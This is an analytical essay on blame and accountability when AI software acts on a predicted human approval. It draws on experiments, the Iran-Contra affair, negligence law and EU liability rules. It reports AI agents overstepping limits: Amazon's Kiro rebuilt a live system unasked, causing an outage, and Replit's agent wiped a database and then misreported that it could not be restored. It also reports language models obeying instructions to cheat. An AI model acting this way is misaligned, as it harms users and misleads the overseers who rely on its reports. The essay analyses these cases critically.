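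Even observers who blame the software may later have to blame someone else, because an AI system cannot be a defendant or pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the company behind the AI system, its user and the system itself. They then learned that the law does not allow an AI system to bear fault, and divided it again among the other three. The answers of three participants, who all started with the same division, show how differently people can do this (figures in per cent):

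| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| One participant's second answer | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Another's | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| A third's | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The first of these second answers gives the company the whole 15%, which fits the view that a company should answer for its AI system as it would for an employee. Such answers were unusual. Participants had blamed the AI system in 97 of the cases they judged, and in 71 of these (73%) the user, the victim or both took on some of its share. Much of the shift was rescaling, as with the participant who kept the remaining three shares in proportion. But in 26 of the 95 cases where Nguyen and colleagues could check for this, the user or the victim received more than rescaling would explain.

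One of their scenarios, in which an AI system deletes important business data, resembles the insulin case. A participant assigned the system 65% of the fault because it had not checked with anyone first, and saw no reason to blame the company behind it, which had not been directly involved in the deletion. This reasoning seems natural, but if the system cannot bear its 65%, it is not obvious who should. In the insulin case, people could easily assign some of the system's share to the person whose name is on the transfer. However, the users in these scenarios had put the AI system to work themselves, so participants may have had better reasons to blame them than to blame an absent overseer.

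### Software that learned from the person it replaces

The predictor in the insulin case learned from the manager's own decisions, so observers might hold her more responsible for its choices than for those of ordinary software. The closest evidence comes from *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved for publishing a blog post after only skimming it. In some versions, Robin wrote the post without a language model. In others, a standard model wrote it, or one trained further on Robin's earlier writing. The post turned out to be either very useful or full of harmful disinformation.

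Robin received more credit for a useful post when the personalised model wrote it than when the standard one did, by about 14 points in the United Kingdom and 18 in the United States and Singapore. The difference in China was 5 points and not statistically significant. For a harmful post, Robin's blame did not differ significantly between the two models except in China, where it was 5 points higher with the personalised model. That difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for participants' experience of language models and their attitudes to technology. British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using either model than for writing the harmful post unaided.

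If the pattern carries over to overseers, observers would credit a manager when software trained on her decisions does well, but would blame her no more for its failures than if it had been trained on strangers' decisions. The experiment cannot show whether they would blame her at all. Participants blamed Robin largely for not checking the post before publishing it, and nobody gave the manager anything to check. One participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." Robin chose to publish the post, but the software put the manager's name on the transfer.

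### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments involved a predicted approval, and no published study seems to have tested how people judge an overseer whose approval an AI system predicted. A suitable experiment would not be hard to run. Participants could read one of four versions of the insulin case:

| Version | What happened | What it would help to test |
|---|---|---|
| Asked | The manager saw the request and approved it | How much people blame her for a given judgment |
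| Predicted correctly | The software predicted a yes, and she would have said yes | Whether a predicted judgment attracts the same blame |
| Predicted wrongly | The software predicted a yes, but she would have refused | Whether people blame her for what she would have done |
| Fixed rule | The software followed a general rule and predicted nothing | Whether using her past decisions adds to her blame |

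Participants would first see only the entry in the record and rate separately how much they blamed the manager, the distributor, the developer and the software. In cases where nobody had asked the manager, half the participants would see "approved by" with her name, and the other half would see "sent automatically, manager not consulted". They would then read what had happened, including whether she knew about the threshold, and rate all four again. Any drop in the manager's blame rating would measure how far the record had misled them. If they still blamed her heavily after learning that she was never asked and knew nothing about the threshold, she would be a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense.

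Researchers should also ask separately who owes the patient an explanation, who deserves blame and who should pay, since a participant might reasonably give three different answers. The AI teammate shifted participants' judgments of Jo by 0.4 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size between two groups, researchers would need about 100 people in each of the design's seven groups, or roughly 700 in all. To learn how overseers feel, they could have other participants approve transfers for an hour and then let them discover that the software had made some in their name.

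### Whether blame keeps overseers careful

The distributor might defend blaming overseers even if it is sometimes unfair. A manager who expects blame for every bad transfer has a strong reason to supervise the software closely, and patients benefit if she does. Nyilasy and colleagues describe the extra responsibility that people accept when they work with AI systems as a positive side effect, because it can prevent responsibility gaps, but they also warn that it may lead to unfair blame.

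The argument works well when the software asks the overseer for approval, because if she expects blame for a careless "yes", she has a reason to read the request. If the software never asks her, the argument depends on what else she can do. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. In real-time oversight, a person stops or corrects individual outputs. In systemic oversight, people look for problems across many outputs and change the system. They also say that an organisation must assign oversight explicitly, and that an overseer must understand when to step in and have the power to do so.

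The manager could not oversee the AI in real time from her meeting. But suppose the distributor had made her responsible for reviewing the log, explained the threshold, and given her the time and authority to change it. Blaming her for neglecting this work would then be fair, and the prospect of blame could make her more careful. If nobody had told her the threshold existed, the prospect of blame could not have made her change it.

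Blame can also make an overseer careful in ways that don't prevent harm. Suppose the manager knows about the threshold and expects blame for any transfer that goes out under her name. Her safest course is to make the software ask her about everything, even a box of bandages. She would have given every approval herself, but patients might be no safer, since Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the number of requests grew. In the drone experiment, the participants who felt least responsible also made the best decisions over the first nine flights, because the AI system had removed all the wrong options. That result depended on the AI system always being right in those flights, but it shows that preventing harm does not always depend on making an overseer feel responsible.

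Blaming the manager may also make other people less careful. Nyilasy and colleagues warn that organisations may learn the wrong lessons if they blame staff for the system's errors. Criticising the pilots of Flight 447 did not replace the tubes on other aircraft. If the distributor looks no further than the manager's name in the record, it may retrain or dismiss her, and the next manager will work with the same threshold.

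## Whether predicted approval launders accountability

*Accountability laundering* means arranging a decision so that those who shaped it no longer appear accountable for it. If the distributor blames the manager whose name is in its records, it avoids explaining why software could empty a clinic's refrigerator based on a 94% estimate. A suspicious clinic might think predicted approval appeals to the distributor partly because it makes transfers look authorised when nobody had to authorise them.

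### Laundering, delegation and accident

Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), explain the idea with a university department. Its chair has the power to abolish a subject called phlogiston studies. She wants to do so but would rather not face the colleagues who teach it, so she hands the decision to a committee whose members she knows to be against the subject. When the teachers complain, she says that the committee decided. On the definition that Rubel and colleagues draw from this case, a person or organisation launders its agency if:

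1. It is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. It ensures that something else, such as a committee or a program, helps to cause what happens there.
3. It suggests, openly or by implication, that this other thing is neutral, reliable or otherwise suited to the job.
4. It thereby obscures how much it contributed to the outcome itself.
5. As a result, it fails to give an adequate account of events for which it is responsible.

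They contrast this chair with another who also expects any committee to abolish the subject but appoints one because she believes departments should govern themselves. She owes her colleagues an explanation of why she set up the committee, and she can give a truthful one. The fifth condition does not apply to her, so she has only delegated the decision.

The two chairs act almost identically and differ mainly in their reasons, which the definition does not mention. This makes the definition harder to apply to a company, where different people may have wanted the same software for different reasons. Rubel and colleagues seem to think a company can launder accountability without having a bad motive at the outset. In 2017, reporters found that Facebook let advertisers target a category of users called "Jew hater". Facebook replied that algorithms had created such categories from users' profiles,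 and that it had never anticipated this use. Rubel and colleagues call this laundering even if Facebook was only careless. So a company can apparently automate something for ordinary commercial reasons and begin laundering only when it answers a complaint.

Laundering also differs from what the economist Dan Davies calls an *accountability sink*. According to Progressive Geographies' *Dan Davies, The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), this is a system that leaves decisions to a complicated rule book or standard procedure, so that nobody can find the source of a mistake. For example, a passenger bumped from a flight may meet only airline staff who are following the rules. Davies writes in *the plurality of accountability (sinks)* that managers create some, but not all, of these sinks deliberately to protect themselves.

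The insulin case could fit any of these descriptions. Suppose the distributor earns more from hospitals and wants to serve them first without telling the clinics. It knows that the manager has approved nearly every hospital request for years, so it installs a predictor trained on her record and tells the clinics that the software follows an experienced manager's judgment. That is what the first chair did. If the distributor only wants to speed up restocking, and tells the clinics that software will move stock without asking anyone, it is delegating. If nobody at either company thought about a clinic's last supplies, the result may be an unintended accountability sink.

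### The charge against predicted approval

Critics could make a more general charge, which does not depend on what a particular distributor wanted:

1. An approval makes an act legitimate because a person answers for having given it.
2. Organisations treat a predicted approval as an approval.
3. Nobody answers for a predicted approval.
4. So a predicted approval makes an act look legitimate although nobody answers for it.

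A court case supports the first premise. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing a report from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely offenders are to reoffend. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had given independent reasons for it, and it prohibited judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and colleagues think this ruling prevents laundering, since a judge still has to explain the sentence. They add that a judge who had merely written that he agreed with the report would have obscured his own part in the decision. A signature therefore carries authority only if the signer can be made to give reasons.

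But acts can be legitimate without anyone approving them individually. Nobody approves each change of a traffic light, and the city answers for how it set the timing. The distributor could likewise defend its transfers by defending the rule behind them, without mentioning the manager's predicted "yes".

The second premise is true of some organisations and false of others. An organisation treats the prediction as an approval if its record reads "approved by" and the manager's name, but not if it reads "sent automatically". An organisation may also be open about using software and still misrepresent what the software measures. Houston's school district used a program to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and in three years it removed between 20% and 25% of those rated ineffective. It defended the program as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. Rubel and colleagues reply that this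 was irrelevant even if true, because pupils' progress is not the same as a teacher's contribution to it. The distributor would make a similar mistake if it cited the manager's predicted agreement as evidence that its transfers were safe.

The third premise is too strong. On Kiener's account, several parties owe the patient an answer, even if none of them can explain the transfer in the way that someone who had approved it could. It is more plausible that the people who owe an answer can easily avoid giving one. They are strongly tempted to do so because each can point to someone else, but whether they do varies between organisations, so the charge does not apply to predicted approval in general.

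### Pointing at the overseer and pointing at the system

The developer and the distributor can shift responsibility to the manager by saying that the software did only what she would have wanted. The closest parallel that Rubel and colleagues discuss is Uber, whose app predicts when high demand will raise fares and encourages drivers to work then. If enough drivers respond, the higher fares may disappear. Uber designed the pricing system and used the forecast to attract the drivers, but its co-founder Travis Kalanick said of such fares, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Describing the forecast as a fact about the market hid Uber's choices.

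A predicted approval lets a developer obscure their own responsibility by citing a fact about another person. "She would have approved" sounds like a report of the manager's wishes, but it leaves out that the developer chose the default threshold, the wording of the predictor's input, and whether the software had to ask her at all.

The manager can instead say that the system decided. This is true of the afternoon in question, but it leaves out whether she kept the threshold knowing what it did. She might add that nobody could have foreseen what a learning system would do. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether responsibility gaps exist, but note that claiming one can itself be a way of laundering. A toy manufacturer that sold a robot without testing whether it could knock over a toddler might say that the robot's learning process was too opaque to predict. That could be true and still draw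 attention away from the missing test.

With these excuses, the distributor refers the patient to the manager, the manager points to the software, and the software's maker says the software learned from the manager. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes what Davies calls the fundamental law of accountability, that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. The case of the lorry driver shows that this is too strict as a claim about who owes an answer, but it works better as advice about complaints. Whoever receives the patient's complaint should be able to change the threshold, or at least reach someone who can.

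A company can also blame the user of an agent that never asked for approval. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes how Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had to repair a fault in a cloud service in December 2025. It deleted and rebuilt the live system without asking anyone, which caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon attributed this to "user error", because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Amazon required two people to approve changes by human engineers, but nobody had extended this rule to the agent. The broad permissions probably were one of the causes, but Amazon's explanation left out why the rule didn't cover its own agent, and the engineer could hardly be held responsible for that.

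### What users agree to

Companies often use their terms of service to settle in advance whom they will hold responsible. Anthropic's terms call what its services do on a user's behalf "Actions" and make the user responsible for "all Actions". ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents, quotes Anthropic's warning that Actions "may not be error free or operate as you intended". A user can thus be responsible for something she did not intend, having been warned that it might happen. Loyal Agents, a project that compared companies' terms in April 2026, found that xAI's consumer terms also rely on user responsibility and a cap on the company's liability.

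Some terms go further. PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk* quotes the bank Chase, which holds people who send an AI agent to its services responsible for the agent's errors even if it "exceeds the authority you gave it". In agency law, the limits of an agent's authority help determine what the principal is responsible for. Under a clause like this, neither those limits nor the quality of any prediction changes the user's responsibility to the bank. She would be responsible even if the agent correctly predicted that she would refuse and then acted anyway.

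There are reasonable arguments for such clauses. A bank can't see what a customer told her agent, and the customer can at least choose which agent to use. A published clause also states openly who bears a loss. It helps launder accountability when a company cites it in place of an explanation. If a user asks why an automated reviewer let her agent delete a database, quoting "you are responsible for all Actions" establishes who will bear the loss but doesn't explain the reviewer's decision. The clause also doesn't affect the claims of people outside the contract. The patient never accepted anyone's terms, so an agreement between the distributor and the software company cannot remove his claim to an answer from either of them. Loyal Agents points out that a company that builds an agent on someone else's model can accept duties towards its own customers even if the model's developer accepts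 none.

### The question Poindexter did not ask

The best-documented case of someone acting on a predicted approval is a human one, the Iran-Contra affair. In 1985 and 1986, the United States secretly sold weapons to Iran, partly to free American hostages in Lebanon. Oliver North, a member of the National Security Council's staff, arranged for some of the profits to go to the Contras, a rebel army fighting the government of Nicaragua, although Congress had cut off military aid to them. His superior John Poindexter, President Reagan's national security adviser, approved the plan. Poindexter expected that Reagan would approve it too, but did not tell him about it.

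Poindexter explained his reasons to Congress in July 1987, in testimony excerpted in the Los Angeles Times' *The Iran-Contra Hearings* (1987). He had worked with Reagan for five and a half years and believed he understood the President's thinking. Reagan had supported the Contras since 1981 and knew other countries and private donors were paying for them. Poindexter was convinced Reagan would agree, but "made a very deliberate decision not to ask the President", so that Reagan could deny knowing about the plan if it leaked. In the transcript published by Brown University, the Senate committee's lawyer asks whether he had believed at the time that the President would have approved, and Poindexter answers, "Absolutely." The lawyer also asks whether the President should have had the choice, given how much the plan might damage him, and Poindexter replies that he had not thought about that.

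Poindexter had better evidence for his prediction than most software would have, but that evidence concerned donations from foreign governments and private citizens. The new plan used the proceeds of selling American government property, for a purpose that Congress had refused to fund. The Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1987) also noted that Reagan's own orders required the President to approve every covert operation personally and in writing. Poindexter's prediction that Reagan would approve did not meet that requirement.

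Reagan disputed the prediction. Time's *The Admiral Takes the Hit* reports that his chief of staff quoted him as saying he would have stopped the plan if he had known about it. In 1990 he testified that he would not have approved it, according to *United States v. John M. Poindexter*, the Independent Counsel's account of the prosecution. By then, saying anything else would have badly damaged him. The time to ask him was February 1986, but nobody did because Poindexter wanted to protect him.

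Reagan's better objection would hold even if Poindexter had guessed right. In his televised address of August 1987 (text at the Reagan Library), he accepted that Poindexter and North believed they were doing what he would have wanted, but said, "I had the right, the obligation, to make my own decision." The right is what Enoch calls sovereignty. The obligation matters more for overseers, because a president decides on behalf of other people, who are entitled to have him consider the question. Reagan added that he, not Poindexter, was ultimately accountable to the American people.

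The congressional committees agreed that ultimate responsibility rested with Reagan. If he did not know what his advisers were doing, they wrote, "he should have". They faulted him for not making clear to his staff that they had to tell him about important actions, and said he had "created or at least tolerated" an environment in which they felt certain they were carrying out his policies. This finding blames Reagan for letting his staff's confidence about his wishes take the place of asking him, not for giving the approval they predicted. A manager who knowingly left a dangerous threshold in place might be blamed in much the same way.

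Poindexter told Congress that the buck stopped with him, but at his 1990 trial for obstructing Congress and lying to it, his lawyers tried to show that the President had approved what he did. The jury convicted him of five felonies. An appeals court overturned the convictions in 1991, mainly because testimony he had given to Congress under immunity had tainted the trial.

Poindexter's account of an uninformed president may not be true. North testified that William Casey, the director of the CIA, had proposed a plan in which North and, if necessary, Poindexter would take the blame. Casey had died by the time of the hearings, and the committees said they could not be sure whether the witnesses were carrying out that plan. If they were, the story about a predicted approval laundered accountability by concealing an approval that Reagan had given.

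Whichever version is true, protecting Reagan required someone else to take responsibility, and Poindexter lost his job and faced prison. Software that acts on a predicted approval can give an overseer the same deniability without anyone planning it or volunteering for the blame. The manager can truthfully say that she did not know, because the software predicted her approval instead of interrupting her meeting to ask.

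An overseer can also take advantage of such an arrangement once it exists. Elliott Abrams, a State Department official, said he had been "careful not to ask North lots of questions". A manager does the same if she suspects that her log contains transfers she would have refused and leaves it unread so that she can keep saying she didn't know.

### Experiments on delegation

In an experiment published in 2012, the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested whether people escape blame by delegating. One participant could divide money equally among four people, divide it unequally in favour of himself and a second participant, or leave the choice to the second participant. The two people who stood to lose from an unequal division could then pay to have money taken away from the others. If the first participant delegated and the second chose the unequal division, the losers punished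 mainly the second. Delegating therefore shifted blame, and the prospect of shifting it gave participants a reason to delegate.

People may also behave worse if they can get what they want without saying it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had participants watch ten rolls of a die in private and paid them according to the numbers they reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others gave instructions to a machine that reported for them. They either wrote a rule for each possible roll, chose a set of example reports for the machine to learn from, or set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Two studies, with 597 and 801 participants, produced almost the same results:

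| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | About 95% |
| Through a machine, with an explicit rule | About 75% |
| Through a machine, by choosing examples | About 50% |
| Through a machine, by setting a goal on a dial | About 15% |

"If the die shows 2, report 6" is an explicit instruction to lie. Turning a dial towards profit has much the same effect, but participants could tell themselves they had only expressed a preference. The bottom figure may exaggerate the difference, because the researchers counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating, but the pattern held when they compared the reported numbers instead. The sums were tiny, though, and nobody in the room lost money when a participant cheated.

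The group that chose examples is the most relevant to predicted approval, since a predictor also learns from examples. Suppose the manager thinks hospitals should always come before villages but would never put that in writing. She can approve every hospital request and let the software learn the pattern. If a clinic complains, no document contains the rule, and she can say the software worked out the rule by itself. The comparison is imperfect because Köbis and colleagues' participants knew they were training a machine, while many overseers may think they are only answering requests.

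Using a machine does not by itself seem to make people request more cheating. In a further study, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human and for a language model. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked the machine for more. When told to cheat fully, about half of the human agents refused to do so, although they were paid to comply, while the language models nearly always obeyed. The models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, and newer ones may refuse more often. A distributor that replaces a human deputy with software may still lose someone who would have objected.

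Delegation doesn't always make people more selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which participants tended to pick human agents who would give the least to others. But the paper reports the opposite tendency for artificial agents in a different game, where a group had to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. The effect of delegation probably depends on what people have to specify when they delegate and on who bears the cost.

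### A recorded prediction and a reflexive click

Defenders of predicted approval can reply that asking an overseer often launders accountability too. Medsker and Virmani argue that required human review frequently serves as a "liability shield". The company can point to the review, and the reviewer becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame even though she may have had neither the information nor the time to judge. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command, and in a log, their approvals would look the same as carefully considered ones.

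A log of clicks contains little more than names and times, but a log of predictions could contain the estimate, the threshold, who set the threshold and when, what the agent knew about the clinic, and the fact that it consulted nobody. An investigator could use such a log to find every transfer that took a clinic's last supply and check whether the estimates for those transfers were reliable. Poindexter's prediction left no such record. He and North destroyed documents, and he deleted 5,012 computer messages in the last week of November 1986. Investigators could recover messages only because the White House kept backup tapes.

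The software would have to create the record when it acts. Medsker and Virmani warn that a system can make up an explanation afterwards, and cite a coding agent from the company Replit that wiped a user's database in 2025 and then wrongly told him that he could not restore it. The distributor would also have to let people outside the company see the record, since a log that only the distributor can read does not help the patient. Someone must also read the record. Reviewing 300 transfers a week at two minutes each would take ten hours, so a reviewer would need to concentrate on the unusual ones.

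The defence is convincing when the alternative is a click that nobody thought about. It is much weaker when the alternative is a considered approval, because a manager who has thought about a transfer can give her reasons for it. Even a manager who merely clicked has to face questions. If she admits that she never read the request, the patient at least gets an honest answer and learns that the manager was at fault. The distributor would therefore do best to record predictions for routine transfers and keep real approvals for the few decisions that the manager has time to consider.

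### Telling laundering from delegation

Motives are hard to prove, but we can often tell whether an arrangement depends on people misunderstanding it. Before the software starts work, we can ask whether the arrangement would still serve its purpose if everyone concerned knew how it worked. The first chair's committee would be useless to her if her colleagues knew that she had chosen it for its answer. If Reagan had known that his adviser was withholding decisions so that he could deny them, he could not have claimed ignorance. The arrangement that saves the manager's time, by contrast, would work just as well if the clinics, the patients and the manager all knew that the software moves routine stock without asking.

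After a harm, one can remove the prediction from the explanation and see what is left:

| Explanation given to the patient | What is left without the prediction or the system |
|---|---|
| Distributor: "Our manager would have approved the transfer." | Nothing |
| Manager: "The system decided." | Nothing about why she kept the threshold |
| Distributor: "We let software move stock unasked to save time, and we did not exclude last supplies." | A choice that the distributor made and the patient can criticise |
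| Developer: "We chose 90% for every product and never considered last supplies." | An admission that it overlooked the danger |

An organisation has delegated, perhaps badly, if someone gives a reason or an admission in her own name besides the predicted approval. If it can offer only the prediction, it is using it to avoid answering. The distributor does not launder accountability merely by installing the software, but it begins to do so if it tells the patient that the manager approved the transfer, or would have, and treats that as a full answer.

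An organisation could still invent a respectable reason afterwards. The distributor that secretly favoured hospitals might say it only wanted faster deliveries. This would be harder if it had to record, before the software first acts, who chose the threshold, why, and which transfers the software must never make without asking. An investigator could then compare the stated purpose with the actual transfers. If the software was supposed to save time on routine restocking but mostly moved scarce drugs from villages to hospitals, the distributor would have to explain the difference.

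An organisation can pass this test and still have done something terrible. If the distributor had openly announced that its software would empty clinics' refrigerators whenever a hospital asked, the patient would have known whom to blame, so the distributor would not have laundered accountability.

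## What the developer answers for

A developer that tells the patient "We chose 90% for every product and never considered last supplies" is admitting what may be a serious fault. The dispatch manager could change one setting, if she knew about it. The software company decided what that setting controlled and had made most of the other important decisions before she saw the product.

### Choices the overseer inherits

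The company decided what the predictor should estimate. Scoring the predictor against managers' quick replies takes little work. Scoring it against the answers they give after a proper briefing takes more work, since someone has to brief them, but a few hundred sample transfers might be enough to show how far the quick replies differ from the briefed ones.

The company also decided how much evidence the software needs before it acts. To be 95% confident that the manager refuses at most 6% of transfers that would leave someone without medicine, a statistician would need to see her approve about 49 of them in a row. Her record contains no such transfers. A developer can have the software count comparable past cases and ask the manager when it finds too few. She could not have added this check herself and was unlikely to guess that it was missing.

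Many customers never change a default, so whoever sets it decides for them. The company could have shipped the software without a default and prevented it from moving anything until the distributor listed the goods that always need a person's approval. Listing them might have taken half an hour.

The developer also designs the log, including any column headed "approved by". It may see more than any single customer. Suppose 20 distributors each notice that a clinic ran short after an automated transfer. Each may blame bad luck, but a developer that receives all 20 logs can recognise a pattern and release an update. So the developer may still have been able to prevent the harm long after it sold the software.

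### When failing to ask is a fault

The threshold is harder to judge, because software that asks about everything is also badly designed. American courts often approach such questions with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In that case, the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a New York pier in January 1944 after workers from a tug had adjusted its lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge, and sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, because the attendant had left the evening before.

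Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a barge owner's duty to take precautions depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the injury it would then cause (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits those precautions is at fault if B is less than P × L. Hand accepted that an attendant could not be expected to stay aboard all the time, but he held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours because the harbour was crowded and crews were constantly moving barges in a hurry.

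Sending a manager a message is a much smaller burden than keeping a man on a barge. It also prevents a loss only if the act is a bad one and she stops it, so for predicted judgments P has two parts. Let *h* be the chance that the act is one the overseer should refuse, *r* the chance that she would stop such an act if asked, *L* the loss and *c* the cost of asking. The developer should have the software ask when:

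c < h × r × L

Suppose asking costs $50 in delay and the manager's time, and *h* is 6%. An attentive overseer might stop 90% of bad acts. For an inattentive one, we can use 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused dangerous commands.

| Loss if a bad act goes ahead | Value of asking an attentive overseer | Value of asking an inattentive overseer | Confidence needed before skipping the question (attentive overseer) |
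|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $5 | $1 | 44% |
| $2,000 | $108 | $16 | 97.2% |
| $20,000 | $1,080 | $163 | 99.7% |

The software is 94% confident in every row, but asking an attentive overseer wastes money in the first row and is clearly worthwhile in the other two. Confidence alone therefore cannot determine whether the software should ask. With an attentive overseer, a flat threshold of 90% is right only for losses of about $556. The software asks too often when the loss is smaller and too rarely when it is larger.

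Asking is less worthwhile when the overseer is inattentive. If the loss is $2,000, asking her costs $50 and is worth $16. The developer therefore has more reason to write better questions. If the loss is $20,000, raising the chance that she stops a bad transfer from 13.6% to 90% would make each question worth about $917 more. "This leaves the clinic without insulin for a week" takes no longer to read than "Transfer 12 vials to City Hospital?" The developer should also avoid needless questions, because people refuse less often as prompts accumulate. Each prompt about bandages may make the manager less likely to notice the one about insulin. If the developer's own prompts made its users inattentive, it can hardly cite their inattention as a reason not to ask them.

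These figures depend on the assumption that a 6% chance that she would refuse is also a 6% chance that she should. That is roughly right if the software predicts her informed answer. Suppose instead that it predicts her quick replies, and that in these she never refuses a sound transfer but stops only 13.6% of the bad ones. If there is a 6% chance that she would refuse, the chance that the transfer is bad is then 0.06 ÷ 0.136, or 44%. A developer that trains its predictor on careless approvals can therefore report 94% confidence in a transfer that has a 44% chance of being bad.

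The calculation assumes that there is no check other than asking. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped only six of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the classifier would have allowed. If the insulin software already had an equally good automated check, also asking an equally inattentive manager would be worth about $7, even with $20,000 at stake. A developer with such a check has a good argument for not asking. A predictor of approval is supposed to let through whatever the overseer would, so it does not count as such a check. The formula also leaves out sound transfers that the manager might wrongly stop. And $50 would be far too low if a hospital patient could not wait for her reply.

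Some losses are hard to price. The patient may reasonably object to anyone weighing his health against ten minutes of a manager's time, especially since the distributor saves the time and he falls ill. But the insulin case doesn't require an exact price. Asking an attentive manager is worthwhile whenever the loss exceeds about $926, and a hospital stay can easily cost more than that, even without counting the patient's suffering.

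The sums are larger for the developer because its rule covers every customer. Suppose 500 of its customers' transfers each year receive this score and would take a clinic's last supply. Asking about all of them would cost $25,000. Attentive overseers would stop about 27 bad transfers, saving $540,000 at $20,000 each.

The developer might reply that automated approval is now normal in the industry. Hand thought that custom might settle whether barges need attendants at night. But he also cited an 1843 case in which a judge held a schooner's owners liable for leaving nobody aboard, although that was the custom in the harbour. Frankfurt Kurnit expects the standard of care for AI agents to change quickly, so courts may later decide that the level of oversight many companies now consider reasonable is negligent.

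A correct prediction may still help the developer in court. If the manager would have approved the transfer even after reading a clear question, the developer was at fault for not having the software ask, but asking would not have kept the insulin in the village. Hand drew a similar distinction. He held the owner responsible for nobody noticing the leak, but he did not blame the attendant's absence for the barge breaking loose, because the men adjusting the lines would have ignored the attendant's protests. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking and none from the collision. The patient would do better to argue that the software should not have been able to empty a clinic's refrigerator without the clinic's agreement, whatever the manager would have said.

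### Product liability in the European Union

Under product liability law, the patient may not have to prove that the developer was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so as of 5 December it does not yet cover any. Member states have until 9 December to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If the distributor had been using the insulin software since the spring, the patient would have to rely on older rules.

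The directive counts software as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. Anyone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer, even if they never bought or used it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts have to consider its design and instructions, how people will foreseeably use it, and how any ability to keep learning affects it. A court could well find that software for moving medicines is defective if it handles a village's last insulin the same way as a box of bandages.

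Courts must also consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to do so. A company that presents its coding agent's automated reviewer as protection against dangerous actions may therefore find it harder to defend itself when the reviewer misses one than a company that promised only fewer interruptions.

Several of the excuses available to the developer do not work under these rules:

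| What the developer might say | The directive's rule |
|---|---|
| "The manager should have changed the setting." | Another party's act or omission does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person (Article 13) |
| "Our contract puts the risk on the distributor." | A contract cannot limit the injured person's claim (Article 15) |
| "The software learned this after we sold it." | A manufacturer remains liable for defects due to software, updates or missing safety updates within its control (Article 11) |
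| "Nobody could have known." | It must prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect (Article 11) |

The last of these defences would be hard to use here, because noticing that clinics can run out of insulin requires no new science. The developer could still recover some of the money from other companies liable for the same product.

The record matters once the patient goes to court. If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the developer has to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, and a court may order it to present that evidence in an easily understandable form. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A developer that never logged the estimate or the threshold has less to disclose, so this rule could reward poor record-keeping. Another rule partly offsets this by requiring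 the court to presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. The developer can rebut that presumption.

The directive covers only death, injury, damage to property that people don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. A freelance programmer may have a claim if a coding agent deletes her family photographs, but not if it deletes her client's database. The directive also gives no general right to recover lost money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive's protection against personal injury with the position of JPMorgan's customers, who bear the losses that the bank's AI agent causes them.

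The directive gives the patient no claim against the medicines distributor for merely using the software, though it would if the distributor had developed the software for its own use. He has to sue the distributor under national law instead, which often means proving fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it. The podcast discussion in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) describes renewed calls for rules like these after incidents involving AI agents. Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were divided in October over reviving them.

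### Whether a prediction counts as human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products and AI systems for listed uses such as recruitment. Software that moves stock between clinics may well fall outside both groups, but systems that the Act covers could also use predictors of approval.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's current version, requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. The developer must build the oversight measures into the system or identify them before the sale for the deployer to carry out.

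A predicted approval cannot be human oversight, because the prediction is an output of the system that the person is supposed to oversee. But Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each act. A system could routinely act on predictions and still comply if its overseer understood what it was doing and could intervene in time. The manager's power to reverse a transfer would be of little use if the insulin left before her meeting ended. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the setting.

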